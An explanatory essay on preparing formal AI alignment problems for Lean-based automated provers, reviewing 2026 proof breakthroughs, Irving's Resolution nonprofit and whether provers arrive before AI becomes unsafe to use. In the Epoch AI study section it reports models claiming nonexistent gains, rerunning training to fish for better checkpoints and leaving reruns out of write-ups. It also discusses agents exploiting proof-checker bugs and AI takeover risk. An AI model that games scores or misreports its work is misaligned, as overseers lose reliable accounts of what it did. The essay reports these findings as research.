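# Preparing formal AI alignment problems for strong automated provers

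## What is a formal alignment problem, and what can AI provers now do?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Most alignment work is experimental. Researchers train a model, look at what it does, and change the training. A smaller, theoretical part of the field tries to define mathematically what a safe system would be, and to prove that some design or training method yields one. A formal alignment problem is a question from this theoretical part written as a formal statement, which is a claim in a logical language exact enough for a computer to check a proof of it.

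A rough candidate might be that, for every AI system in some class and every supervisor who can check only short arguments, the system scores highest when its answers are true. This is not yet formal, because "AI system", "supervisor", "short" and "scores" all need mathematical definitions. Of the many possible definitions, some would make the claim trivial and others would make it false.

Theoretical research involves at least three jobs: choosing the definitions and the statement, finding a proof, and working out what the theorem means for its intended subject, which in alignment is a real AI system. In mathematics, the same people usually did all three and had little reason to separate them. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that the difficulty of proving kept these jobs together. People who proved a hard theorem mostly didn't have to give separate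 attention to its direction and significance, but that changed once machines could produce valid proofs in bulk. He is writing about pure mathematics, where a community may value a theorem simply because it finds the theorem interesting. Alignment theorists have less freedom, since a theorem about supervisors is of little use to them if no real supervisor resembles the one in the theorem.

AI systems have become very good at finding proofs, but it is far less clear how much they have changed the work that comes before and after a proof.

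### How Lean checks a proof

Van Doorn (2024), in *The internals of Lean*, distinguishes proof assistants, which check the user's proof of a statement, from automated theorem provers, which take only the statement and try to find a proof. Current AI systems combine the two. A model drafts a proof, the proof assistant returns any error messages, and the model tries again until the proof passes or the model gives up. These systems usually use Lean, a proof assistant that Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib.

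Lean is also a programming language, and it checks proofs the way programming languages check types. In most programming languages every expression has a type, such as "whole number" or "list of names", and the computer can check that a function declared to return a number does return one. Lean extends this to mathematics. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term (an expression) of that type. De Moura (2026), *Lean*, a set of slides from May, uses oddness as an example. A number n is odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1, so a proof that 3 is odd consists of a specific k and a proof that 3 = 2k + 1. The proof on the slide uses k = 2, which gives 5, so Lean rejects it. Lean would accept the proof with k = 1.

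Here is a slightly longer statement, adapted from the home page of Lean:

```
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop :=
  1 < p ∧ ∀ d, 1 < d → d < p → ¬ d ∣ p

theorem has_prime_factor (n : Nat) (h : 1 < n) :
    ∃ p, IsPrime p ∧ p ∣ n := by
  sorry
```

In words, the definition is that a natural number p is prime when p is greater than 1 and no d greater than 1 and smaller than p divides p. The theorem is that if n is a natural number greater than 1, then there is a p such that p is prime and p divides n. The part of the theorem before `:=` is the statement, and the proof goes after it. Here, `sorry` stands in for the missing proof. It closes any goal, so a file that contains it can compile without proving anything (Abramov 2025, *The Math Is Haunted*).

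This lets a person settle a statement now and leave the proof for later. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several AI agents that turns research papers into Lean this way. One agent first writes a skeleton of the whole paper in which every statement is well-formed and every proof is a `sorry`. Other agents start proving only after a second agent has compared the main statements with the ones the human researchers specified. A question bank for alignment, meaning a list of precise problems prepared in advance for a prover, could likewise consist of definitions and statements, with a `sorry` in place of each proof.

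People and AI systems rarely write proof terms directly. They write tactics, which are short commands that build the term for them. A tactic may be very clever or full of bugs without affecting correctness, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished term against the rules of the logic. Users therefore need to trust only the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became good enough in 2026 to find a few bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people began to wonder whether an AI agent would exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unasked, but Lean's developers encouraged outsiders to write many independent checkers, and there were 36 by December. Breitner built one of them, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof of its own soundness.

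The kernel guarantees that this proof proves this statement from these axioms. It cannot guarantee that the statement is faithful, meaning that it expresses what its author meant. Suppose someone deletes `1 < p ∧` from the definition above. The number 1 now counts as prime, since nothing lies between 1 and 1. Because 1 divides everything, the theorem has a one-line proof, which the kernel accepts even though it does not establish anything about prime factors. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries that AI-written Lean may verify a different theorem from the intended one, not that it will have bugs. A better checker cannot close this gap entirely. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, point out that Lean can certify that a proof is well-typed and complete, but that comparing a formal theorem with its source in ordinary language is undecidable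 and so needs a judge.

Most readers would catch the mistake about primes. A definition of "deception" that somebody wrote three weeks ago is a harder thing to proofread.

### From olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2024 the state of the art was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned through reinforcement learning to prove statements in Lean. It reached the silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later Harmonic's Aristotle reached the gold-medal standard.

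The results from 2026 are much stronger. Gasarch (2026) chronicles them in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*. When OpenAI's AI settled a well-known geometry question of Paul Erdős in May, Gasarch thought it possible that such results would stay rare. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten more open problems. On 8 September, it announced a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Another 722 manuscripts, on 372 major open problems, followed on 6 October. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reckoned that if they held up, they would amount to more progress in theoretical computer science in a day than in the previous three decades.

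One of the October results concerns the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows with n. The schoolbook method needs about $n^3$ operations, and Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.807 in 1969. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) lists the later improvements, which reached 2.376 in 1990 and 2.371177 in August 2026, a reduction of about 0.005 in 36 years. The October manuscript lowered the exponent to $2.25+\epsilon$ for any positive $\epsilon$, with a formalization in Lean.

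The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis deserves more detail, because it shows how much can remain to be done after a proof exists. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain simple form can come out true. With n variables there are $2^n$ ways of assigning true and false, and one can always try them all. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that nothing is fundamentally faster: there is some constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time $2^{cn}$. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm whose running time, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) sets out, is at most a polynomial in the size of the formula multiplied by

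$$2^{C\,n\,g(n)}, \qquad g(n)=\frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}},$$

where C is a constant and n is again the number of variables. The factor g(n) shrinks towards zero as n grows. Whatever c one picks, the exponent therefore ends up below cn, and the hypothesis is false. The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough. Anthropic released a proof of its own soon afterwards, two researchers quickly posted simpler ones, and a month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, described a simpler one still.

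Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis, and they have lost their support. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the paper's own parameters to calculate when the new algorithm starts to beat exhaustive search. On every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, the algorithm is an exhaustive search, and no computer could store a larger input. He also checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. So a faithful statement with a valid proof overturned the theory of the subject without changing how such formulas are solved in practice. An alignment theorem about what happens "in the limit" would raise the same question of when the result starts to matter in practice. OpenAI, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, calls such manuscripts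 "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the zeros apart from a well-understood "trivial" series have real part ½. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the following day, on four grounds:

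1. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers, con-leche among them, accepted the exported proof.

According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, the whole claim is in two files, and the other 175,185 contain the supporting argument. A reader can therefore learn what Alpöge proved from those two files and leave the rest for a computer to check.

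Five days later a group at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it also passed all his checks. People have been slower to understand the argument. The 22 November draft of Rubinstein's guide to it, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen intermediate claims that the guide itself does not prove.

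Other results followed within days. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and researchers had seen it since the late 1970s as an easier problem to solve first. The two releases suggest that this level of ability is not limited to one system.

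AI provers still have limits. P versus NP is open, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it received before the October release, which implies a list of more than 3,700. At that rate, a bank of a hundred alignment problems would yield fewer than ten answers. The rate for alignment problems may differ, because many able people have already tried and failed to solve the famous open problems, while few have worked on most formal alignment problems.

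The results also differ in how much human help they took. According to Quanta Magazine, as relayed by the digest in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge guided Claude for months. Anyone who gives hard alignment questions to a prover should probably plan for some prolonged human guidance.

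### General models and autoformalization

Unlike AlphaProof, which did one thing, the systems behind the 2026 results are mostly general models, the same sort that write software and answer questions. De Moura's March talk, *Lean* (2026), described an early example in which a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted a widely used compression library into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. De Moura commented that nobody had expected this to be possible yet.

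For a more direct comparison, Jana and colleagues gave theorems and proofs in ordinary mathematical prose to a range of systems and counted how often the resulting Lean code was complete and stated the right theorem. Aristotle, the specialised prover, succeeded 18.4% of the time, while the general coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI) succeeded 41.9% and 34.1% of the time. With the researchers' own Lean-specific tooling, the two agents rose to 79.8% and 62.4%. So specialisation still helps, but as a layer around a general model. This suits alignment work, because a narrow prover needs a finished formal statement before it can start, whereas a general model can also read the source paper, suggest definitions, and discuss why one of them fails. Snider (2026) goes further in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, taking the Riemann proof as evidence that AI could automate alignment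 research itself.

The task in that comparison is called autoformalization, the translation by AI of ordinary mathematical writing into formal statements and proofs. Hales illustrates how fast it has advanced. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years of human labour and some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The mathematics was not new, because the model followed an exposition published in 1995, as the Xena blog's *FLT* (2026) explains. Kevin Buzzard, who writes the blog, had been formalizing a more modern proof by hand. Autoformalization is also no longer confined to the large companies. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a frontier model can verify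 their own papers.

Alignment theorists used to have a good reason not to formalise their work. Writing Lean was slow and specialised, and few people would have spent a year on a definition they expected to revise. AI can now quickly turn a prose draft into a Lean file and redo the proofs if the theorist changes the definition.

Getting the meaning of a formal statement right is the least dependable part of the translation, and the part alignment needs most. Jana and colleagues cite a benchmark of research-level statements on which the best agent's code compiled 61.8% of the time but had the right meaning 11.2% of the time. For Fermat's Last Theorem, human mathematicians supplied the target statements. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) broadly favours large-scale formalization but warns that a careless effort would more likely do lasting damage than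 merely waste resources.

How hard a problem is to state formally depends largely on which definitions already exist. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was close to an ideal case because its formal statement was already in Mathlib. The Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, is much harder to state formally. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes a proposed Lean version that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture, because the library lacks some of the concepts. Mathematicians at least agree on what those concepts are. An alignment theorist would have to write definitions of "supervisor", "honest answer" or "intended goal" and also persuade colleagues that the definitions are right.

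## Why prepare formal problems before provers can solve them?

In December 2024, an undergraduate argued in the forum post *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* that alignment theorists should write such definitions before strong provers arrived.

### The argument from 2024

The post argued that theoretical AI safety work could stay relevant even if powerful AI is close, contrary to a common view in the field that such work is promising mainly if powerful AI is a long way off. AI abilities do not all improve at the same rate, and formal proof should improve early because its training signal is clean. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. For most tasks somebody has to judge what counts as success, and the model may learn to fool the judge. With formal proofs, a proof assistant simply accepts or rejects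 each attempt, and developers can run it as often as they like. AlphaProof had already reached the olympiad silver standard this way, and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had just announced, had made a large jump on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems.

From this the author predicted an unusual period in which theorists could put questions to the equivalent of a brilliant PhD student, or someone better, at any hour, while AI was still fairly poor at long-range planning. Posing problems, rather than solving them, would then hold theorists back. So the author advised them to agree on formal definitions in every field that alignment theory touches, without spending time on proofs of known theorems. The author also advised each researcher to write a bank of 100 to 1,000 questions, so that people wouldn't waste the first week or two with a new prover deciding what to ask it.

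The author also wanted theorists to insist on formal verification, because most models at the time hid or played down the gaps in proofs they could not finish. *Aristotle* (2025), the paper on Harmonic's prover, says that checking a complicated proof in ordinary language can be almost as hard for a person as creating one. Without a proof assistant, a theorist with a thousand machine-written proofs would be held up by checking them.

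The argument depends mostly on the claim that posing questions will be the scarce skill, and alignment researchers had debated something close to this before. In one early proposal, people would enter only definitions, all the way down to set theory, and no proofs. A model would train by trying to prove or disprove random well-formed statements. Since a computer program is also a mathematical object, researchers could then ask for short programs that solve a toy problem and have many short theorems true of them, in the hope of getting foundational research out of formal logic. They would need a way to filter out dull theorems, such as discarding any that a model a tenth of the size could also prove.

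A more ambitious thought experiment imagined a "proof oracle" that takes a problem stated about as precisely as an olympiad question, formalises it, proves it and explains the proof. Suggested uses ranged from encryption that no future AI could break to a chatbot that is provably helpful, harmless and honest. Another was to solve alignment outright. An AI would count as aligned if a simulation of all living people, with unlimited time to study the world the AI had made, would agree that it was aligned.

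Critics replied that many of these requests are not statements anyone could prove. They pointed to the "diamond problem" of designing an AI that reliably pursues the single goal of making diamond. People had worked on a formal specification of it for years, and a theorem prover normally takes the specification as its input. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in the oracle's first step, turning a request into a formal statement. The idea's main defender conceded that only two or three of twenty suggested uses would be practical soon, but thought this enough to refute the claim that provers would not help at all.

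The critics' point supports the claim that posing problems is the bottleneck, but it also makes a bank of 1,000 questions per researcher look very hard to write. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), a post about using formal methods to supervise AI, is more optimistic. It argues that if mathematics can express most of what people care about, many problems of oversight reduce to whether one is asking the right question, and it suggests that even love might be formally expressible. The post may be right, but a theorist needs a definition that somebody can write down soon and that colleagues will accept, which is a much stronger requirement than that a definition exists in principle.

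### How the forecast fared

The post gave theorists two to three months to prepare, which put the deadline around March 2025. A commenter who broadly agreed with the advice disputed this number, saying the period could easily last several years because there was little evidence that OpenAI's reasoning models had generalised beyond mathematics and coding. This objection seems to be about how long the opportunity would last, whereas the post's deadline was about when it would begin.

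The post's predicted start date was too early. In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 of the best reasoning models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad and found "substantial limitations" in their ability to write rigorous proofs in ordinary language. In July, *Seed-Prover* (2025) reported that ByteDance's system had proved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean, after human experts had translated all six into formal statements. The successor system was stronger, but *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reported in December that it could not make significant mathematical contributions comparable to those of human experts. Olympiad problems are designed to be solved without research papers, while real progress in mathematics usually draws on many of them.

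The Erdős result came in May 2026 and OpenAI's mass release in October. The forecast was off by about four months if "near-superhuman" means olympiad proofs at the gold-medal standard, and by more than a year if it means solving problems that mathematicians could not. The direction was still right, and anyone who followed the post's advice in 2024 would have had more time than the forecast implied.

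The author tried to follow it. When a reader asked what the question bank looked like so far, the author replied that it did not exist, "because the language to ask the questions doesn't exist yet". After a few weeks of learning Lean, the author had found that its community had not formalised most of the necessary objects, including probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria (combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone). A project to define them quickly grew too large for one student, and winter break had ended.

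A little of this groundwork already existed. Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, had formalized a theorem about debate in Lean the year before. In debate, AI systems argue with each other so that a weaker judge can reach the right answer. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calls the theorem a baby step but notes that the basic setting is now in place for follow-up results. Kevin Buzzard, who is among the best-known users of Lean, asked whether "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5" in the statement were marks out of five. They were probabilities of success, which only needed to exceed one half. Alignment theorists should probably expect to explain their formal statements at some length, even to Lean experts.

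Much of the missing language has since become easier to supply. *GameTheory (Lean 4)*, a library for finite games, defines Nash equilibria and proves that they exist. Axiom Math's *Notes from the frontier* lists far larger projects from the last months of 2026, in which the company formalised whole areas of mathematics in Lean. One is the classification of finite simple groups, which the company calls the longest proof in the history of mathematics. Axiom Math's prover then used that library to formalise thirty more published theorems.

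This changes which preparation is worth doing. In 2024 it made sense to ask for a crash programme to copy textbook definitions into Lean. In late 2026 a theorist who needs a standard object can probably have an AI formalise it quickly and then check the result. But no textbook defines "honest answer", so AI has no definition to copy. The old advice still applies to concepts like that, and the work is mostly conceptual, with learning Lean the smaller part.

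### Irving's argument from verifiable reward

Irving now makes a version of the argument that depends less on dates. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he worries that all experiments so far have measured models that people can still more or less supervise. He expects behaviour to shift around the point where models pass human ability, and he does not trust good behaviour to carry over. He compares this to a Go program that trains only against one weak, fixed opponent. The program learns to exploit that opponent's mistakes, gets worse at Go, and loses badly to a strong player. A supervisor who is weaker than the model might be in the weak opponent's position.

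Researchers therefore need a way to study systems that do not exist yet. They can experiment on the strongest current models, or design small experiments that reproduce an obstacle they expect later. They can also write a mathematical model of a superintelligent system and ask whether a given training method would work on it. Irving thinks AI companies experiment on current models and do hardly any theory because experiments have worked in machine learning for decades. He grants that they might be right.

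Irving expects theory to speed up because a proof is "a purely verifiable reward". Models are better at tasks with such a reward, so AI might automate theory faster than experimental work. The 2024 post had predicted a period in which AI could prove theorems but not plan. Irving's argument requires only that models be better at proofs than at vaguer tasks for a while. He expects them to become good at those tasks too, after a lag that he guesses is shorter than years.

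Proof assistants can provide a verifiable reward for proofs but not for theory, because they can't check whether a model of superintelligence leaves out something essential. Irving accepts this limit and has people look for definitions and decide how to model the situation, while AI systems working under them expand on conjectures, prove them, search for counterexamples and run numerical experiments.

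He would like, for example, a drastically simplified account of modern training in which a developer trains a model on existing text, has it generate data, trains it on that data, and repeats. He hopes this simple process would reproduce some odd effects from real experiments, such as "subliminal learning", in which a model that likes owls generates lists of numbers and a second model trained on those numbers comes to like owls. If it did, theorists could use it to prove which training methods preserve good traits. Finding the right simplification is part of posing the problem, and there is no obvious way to score attempts at it.

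Irving hopes that the right definitions are shallow, though he says that "hope is not like a lot of probability". Deep theory that takes decades to build would come too late. A good way of modelling an AI that combines heuristics with limited computing speed might produce results in six months or a year. His evidence is mainly that few people have tried, which is a reasonable argument for looking for shallow definitions but weak evidence that they exist.

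### Resolution

In 2026 Irving and colleagues founded a nonprofit based on this argument. It launched as Sequent but became Resolution two weeks later because a formal verification startup was already called Sequent (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). The founding team comes from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, which studies alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn. One founder, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured position in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus.

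In its launch post, Resolution set a target of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, and hoped to raise an initial $100–150 million. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that this single funder then supplied $160 million, after a six-week process. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. The 2024 author had tried to start a similar effort over a winter break.

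Resolution describes its plan as a portfolio. The areas on its initial list are:

- scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people, helped by AI, supervise systems whose work they cannot check unaided;
- learning theory, on what training produces and when;
- heuristic arguments, on working out mechanistically what a model knows and estimating the probability of rare behaviour;
- game theory, including the study of idealised agents;
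- personas, on how a model's character traits hang together and change in training.

Resolution does not think any single one of these is highly likely to succeed, but it hopes that partial success in one will fill a gap in another. For example, game theory might show that honest answers are an equilibrium of debate, but this would be useless if training never reached the equilibrium. Whether training reaches it is a question for learning theory. Resolution wants to prove guarantees of the form "with enough training and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low", under stated assumptions about the training process. It does not expect to prove those assumptions for neural networks, but it wants developers to move their training closer to the conditions of the theorems, even if the conditions never strictly hold.

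The plan also relies on theory to filter the results of automated research, which can produce a lot of apparent progress that isn't real. Resolution writes that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even a pseudo-proof is worth hundreds, but gives no calculation for these numbers. The better argument is that theories and experiments tend to fail in different ways, so a false result is less likely to get past both. That works only if the theorem and the experiment are about the same phenomenon. The filter is also weaker when nobody has checked the proof formally, and Resolution plans to begin with informal mathematics, which the 2024 post would have ruled out. Autoformalization has improved since then, so this disagreement is smaller than it would once have been.

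Resolution acknowledges that its proofs will be about toy models, so experiments could still add confidence even after a formal proof. It says that current AI models are worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems to prove, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It is not confident that automation will work in time.

It refers readers to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) for more detail. That paper, co-written by Resolution founders Irving and Jacob Pfau, distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria of success, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree about what counts as success. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, but deciding what the theorem implies about a real model is fuzzy, and so is combining many results into an overall judgement of safety. If the results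 all share an assumption, a hundred of them can provide little more evidence than one. The paper also argues that training for human approval leaves AI-written research with the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Since Lean catches only the mistakes inside a proof, a faster prover makes careful work on definitions and interpretation more valuable.

### A project of 100 days

A simple calculation shows how much a prover can save, and what preparation adds. Suppose a project takes 30 days to pose, 60 days to prove and 10 days to interpret. With a prover that works s times as fast as people, the total in days is

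$$T(s) = 30 + \frac{60}{s} + 10.$$

Without a prover (s = 1), the project takes 100 days. A prover 20 times faster does the 60 days of proving in 3, so the project takes 43 days, which is only 2.3 times faster. No prover, however fast, can bring the total below 40 days, because posing and interpreting still take that long. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

If the team posed the question before the prover arrived, only 13 days of work remain afterwards, 3 to prove and 10 to interpret. The work still takes 43 days in total, but the team does 30 of them before the prover is available.

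The example assumes that each stage happens once, in order. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a nonprofit founded by researchers from cryptography and other fields to define safety rigorously. It expects definitions and constructions to develop together, as they did in cryptography, where a new protocol may reveal the right concept and an impossibility result may require restating the problem. Suppose the prover finds in 3 days that the prepared statement is trivially true, and the team needs 15 days to repair it. The project then takes 3 + 15 + 3 + 10 = 31 days after the prover arrives, instead of 13. A team that started from nothing and made the same mistake would need 61 days, so preparation still saves 30, but answers no longer come from the bank almost at once.

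It also assumes that AI helps only with proving, although general models can help with definitions too. If they halve the time for posing, an unprepared team needs 15 + 3 + 10 = 28 days. Preparation then takes 30 days now and saves 15 days later, so it is worthwhile only if the later days are at least twice as valuable as days now.

The most optimistic assumption is that the prover succeeds. Even at a success rate of one in ten, which is better than OpenAI's system achieved before its October release, a team would have to pose ten questions for each answer, taking 300 days at 30 days per question. This pace is also a problem for the 2024 post, since even 100 questions would take one researcher more than eight years. A bank of that size is feasible only if most of its questions share definitions, so that the theorist defines "supervisor" once and then asks fifty questions about it. This is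 a good reason to keep the post's order, which puts definitions before questions.

Finally, the value of moving 30 days forward depends on how long strong provers stay useful to alignment researchers. If researchers have three months after these provers arrive before AI becomes too dangerous to rely on or events make the research irrelevant, 30 days is a third of the available time. If they have three years, it is less than 3%, and a theorist who prepared nothing would lose little.

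## Will provers be strong while AI systems are still safe to use for research?

The case for preparing depends on AI becoming better than people at proving theorems well before it becomes too dangerous to use for research. By late 2026, AI is better than people at proving theorems for many kinds of problem. It is harder to say when AI becomes too dangerous, partly because that depends on how it is used. A system that is unsafe to connect to the internet might still be safe to use for proofs.

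### Whether the Riemann proof is good news

Some people took the Riemann proof as a bad sign for AI safety. By Snider's summary, they argue that models that make such leaps in mathematics will soon make them in AI research, so very powerful AI is close, may arrive abruptly, and will probably defeat current alignment methods. Before the proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, had named the Riemann hypothesis as a dangerous threshold. Snider agrees that powerful AI is close, but he doesn't think the proof should make anyone more pessimistic about the outcome.

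Snider treats the Riemann proof as a counterexample to the standard objection to automating alignment research, which is that any AI clever enough to do it is too dangerous to trust with it. Claude did superhuman mathematics, was reliable enough for a user to leave it alone on a computer for weeks, and showed no broad desire to act in the world. He thinks it was lucky that superhuman research came before "broad real-world autonomy", because AI companies are training for autonomy too. He suggests that an AI that can work through 175,000 Lean files might also be able to work through the billions of features inside neural networks that researchers would like to understand.

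This is one project that went well, and Alpöge guided it for months, so it only partly tested what Claude does when left alone. A commenter also reasonably asked what "broad real-world autonomy" means if research doesn't count as an example. The general models that prove theorems now know about people and the physical world, so they don't fit the older hope that a prover would be safe because it needed no such knowledge. AlphaProof may have fit it.

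Another commenter, Random Developer, replied that automated safety research helps only if there is something for it to find. The commenter suspects that no alignment exists beyond the weak kind developers have now, which would fail the first time a superintelligence had a strong reason to defeat it. In this commenter's view, the proof is excellent news if robust alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. If it is considerably harder than P versus NP, the proof mainly shows that AI would make a fantastic graduate student for whoever is building the next AI, and lasting progress on alignment may still be very far off. The commenter admits that this is an intuition and not an argument.

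This reply applies a little less to formal work than to other alignment research, because a prover can also prove that something is impossible. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Resolution would count evidence of obstacles to alignment as a success, since it could change what companies do or help them coordinate. A theorem that no training method in some broad class can produce a robustly aligned system would give developers a much better reason to stop than a hunch would. But someone would first have to define "robustly aligned", and failing to find a good method after a long search would not prove that none exists.

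### How far proving is ahead of research

Snider's ordering is more convincing if AI is clearly worse at open-ended research than at proofs. Two studies from 2026 suggest that it is.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which people had just invented (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning on code and mathematics gives a model a single score for each attempt. SDPO, which *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced, also turns written feedback, such as error messages, into a much more detailed training signal. The test used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time in a sandbox without internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

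On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Its method made training much slower, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed that it had. Both models also repeated near-identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still didn't fully match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

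In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research questions with no single score to improve. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU time and full access to the web to write its own paper on the question. The researchers who wrote the original paper graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. One of the questions was about the structure of AI personas and how far developers can control them, which is close to one of Resolution's research areas.

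The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken GPU machines. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question on this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the research was poor, and the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal existed. Over fifteen rounds, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways.

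Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. There is also a problem with comparing these failures to the famous proofs. OpenAI's prover solved fewer than one in ten of the problems it received before October, and the public mostly heard about the successes. An AI that succeeded at open-ended research 10% of the time would still fail two tests out of two with probability $0.9^2 = 81\%$. On the other hand, those problems had defeated mathematicians for years, whereas the NeurIPS questions were ones that a team of researchers could answer in months.­

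Larger and newer tests gave similar results. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that none of the 135 AI-written papers assessed met all the criteria scientists had set. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two in the title, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. The evaluation nonprofit METR added tasks that need judgement to its tests in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. None of these studies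 covers alignment theory, but scoring philosophical arguments is probably the closest task to judging whether a definition of "honest answer" is good.

### How long the lead may last

Irving expects the lead to be short because companies are already working to close it. He believes they use models' own critiques to train them on work that no program can check, and buy data for tasks where users find the models weak. He thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive in two to three years, but that it could take ten, and he hopes it does.

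Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, expects less time. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), an interview he gave as a private citizen, he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover in that year is closer to 10% than to 1%. If the chance of superintelligence stayed at one in three every year, the cumulative chance would reach 50% after about 20 months. The 30 days that a prepared team saves would then be about 5% of the time available, a useful but modest gain.

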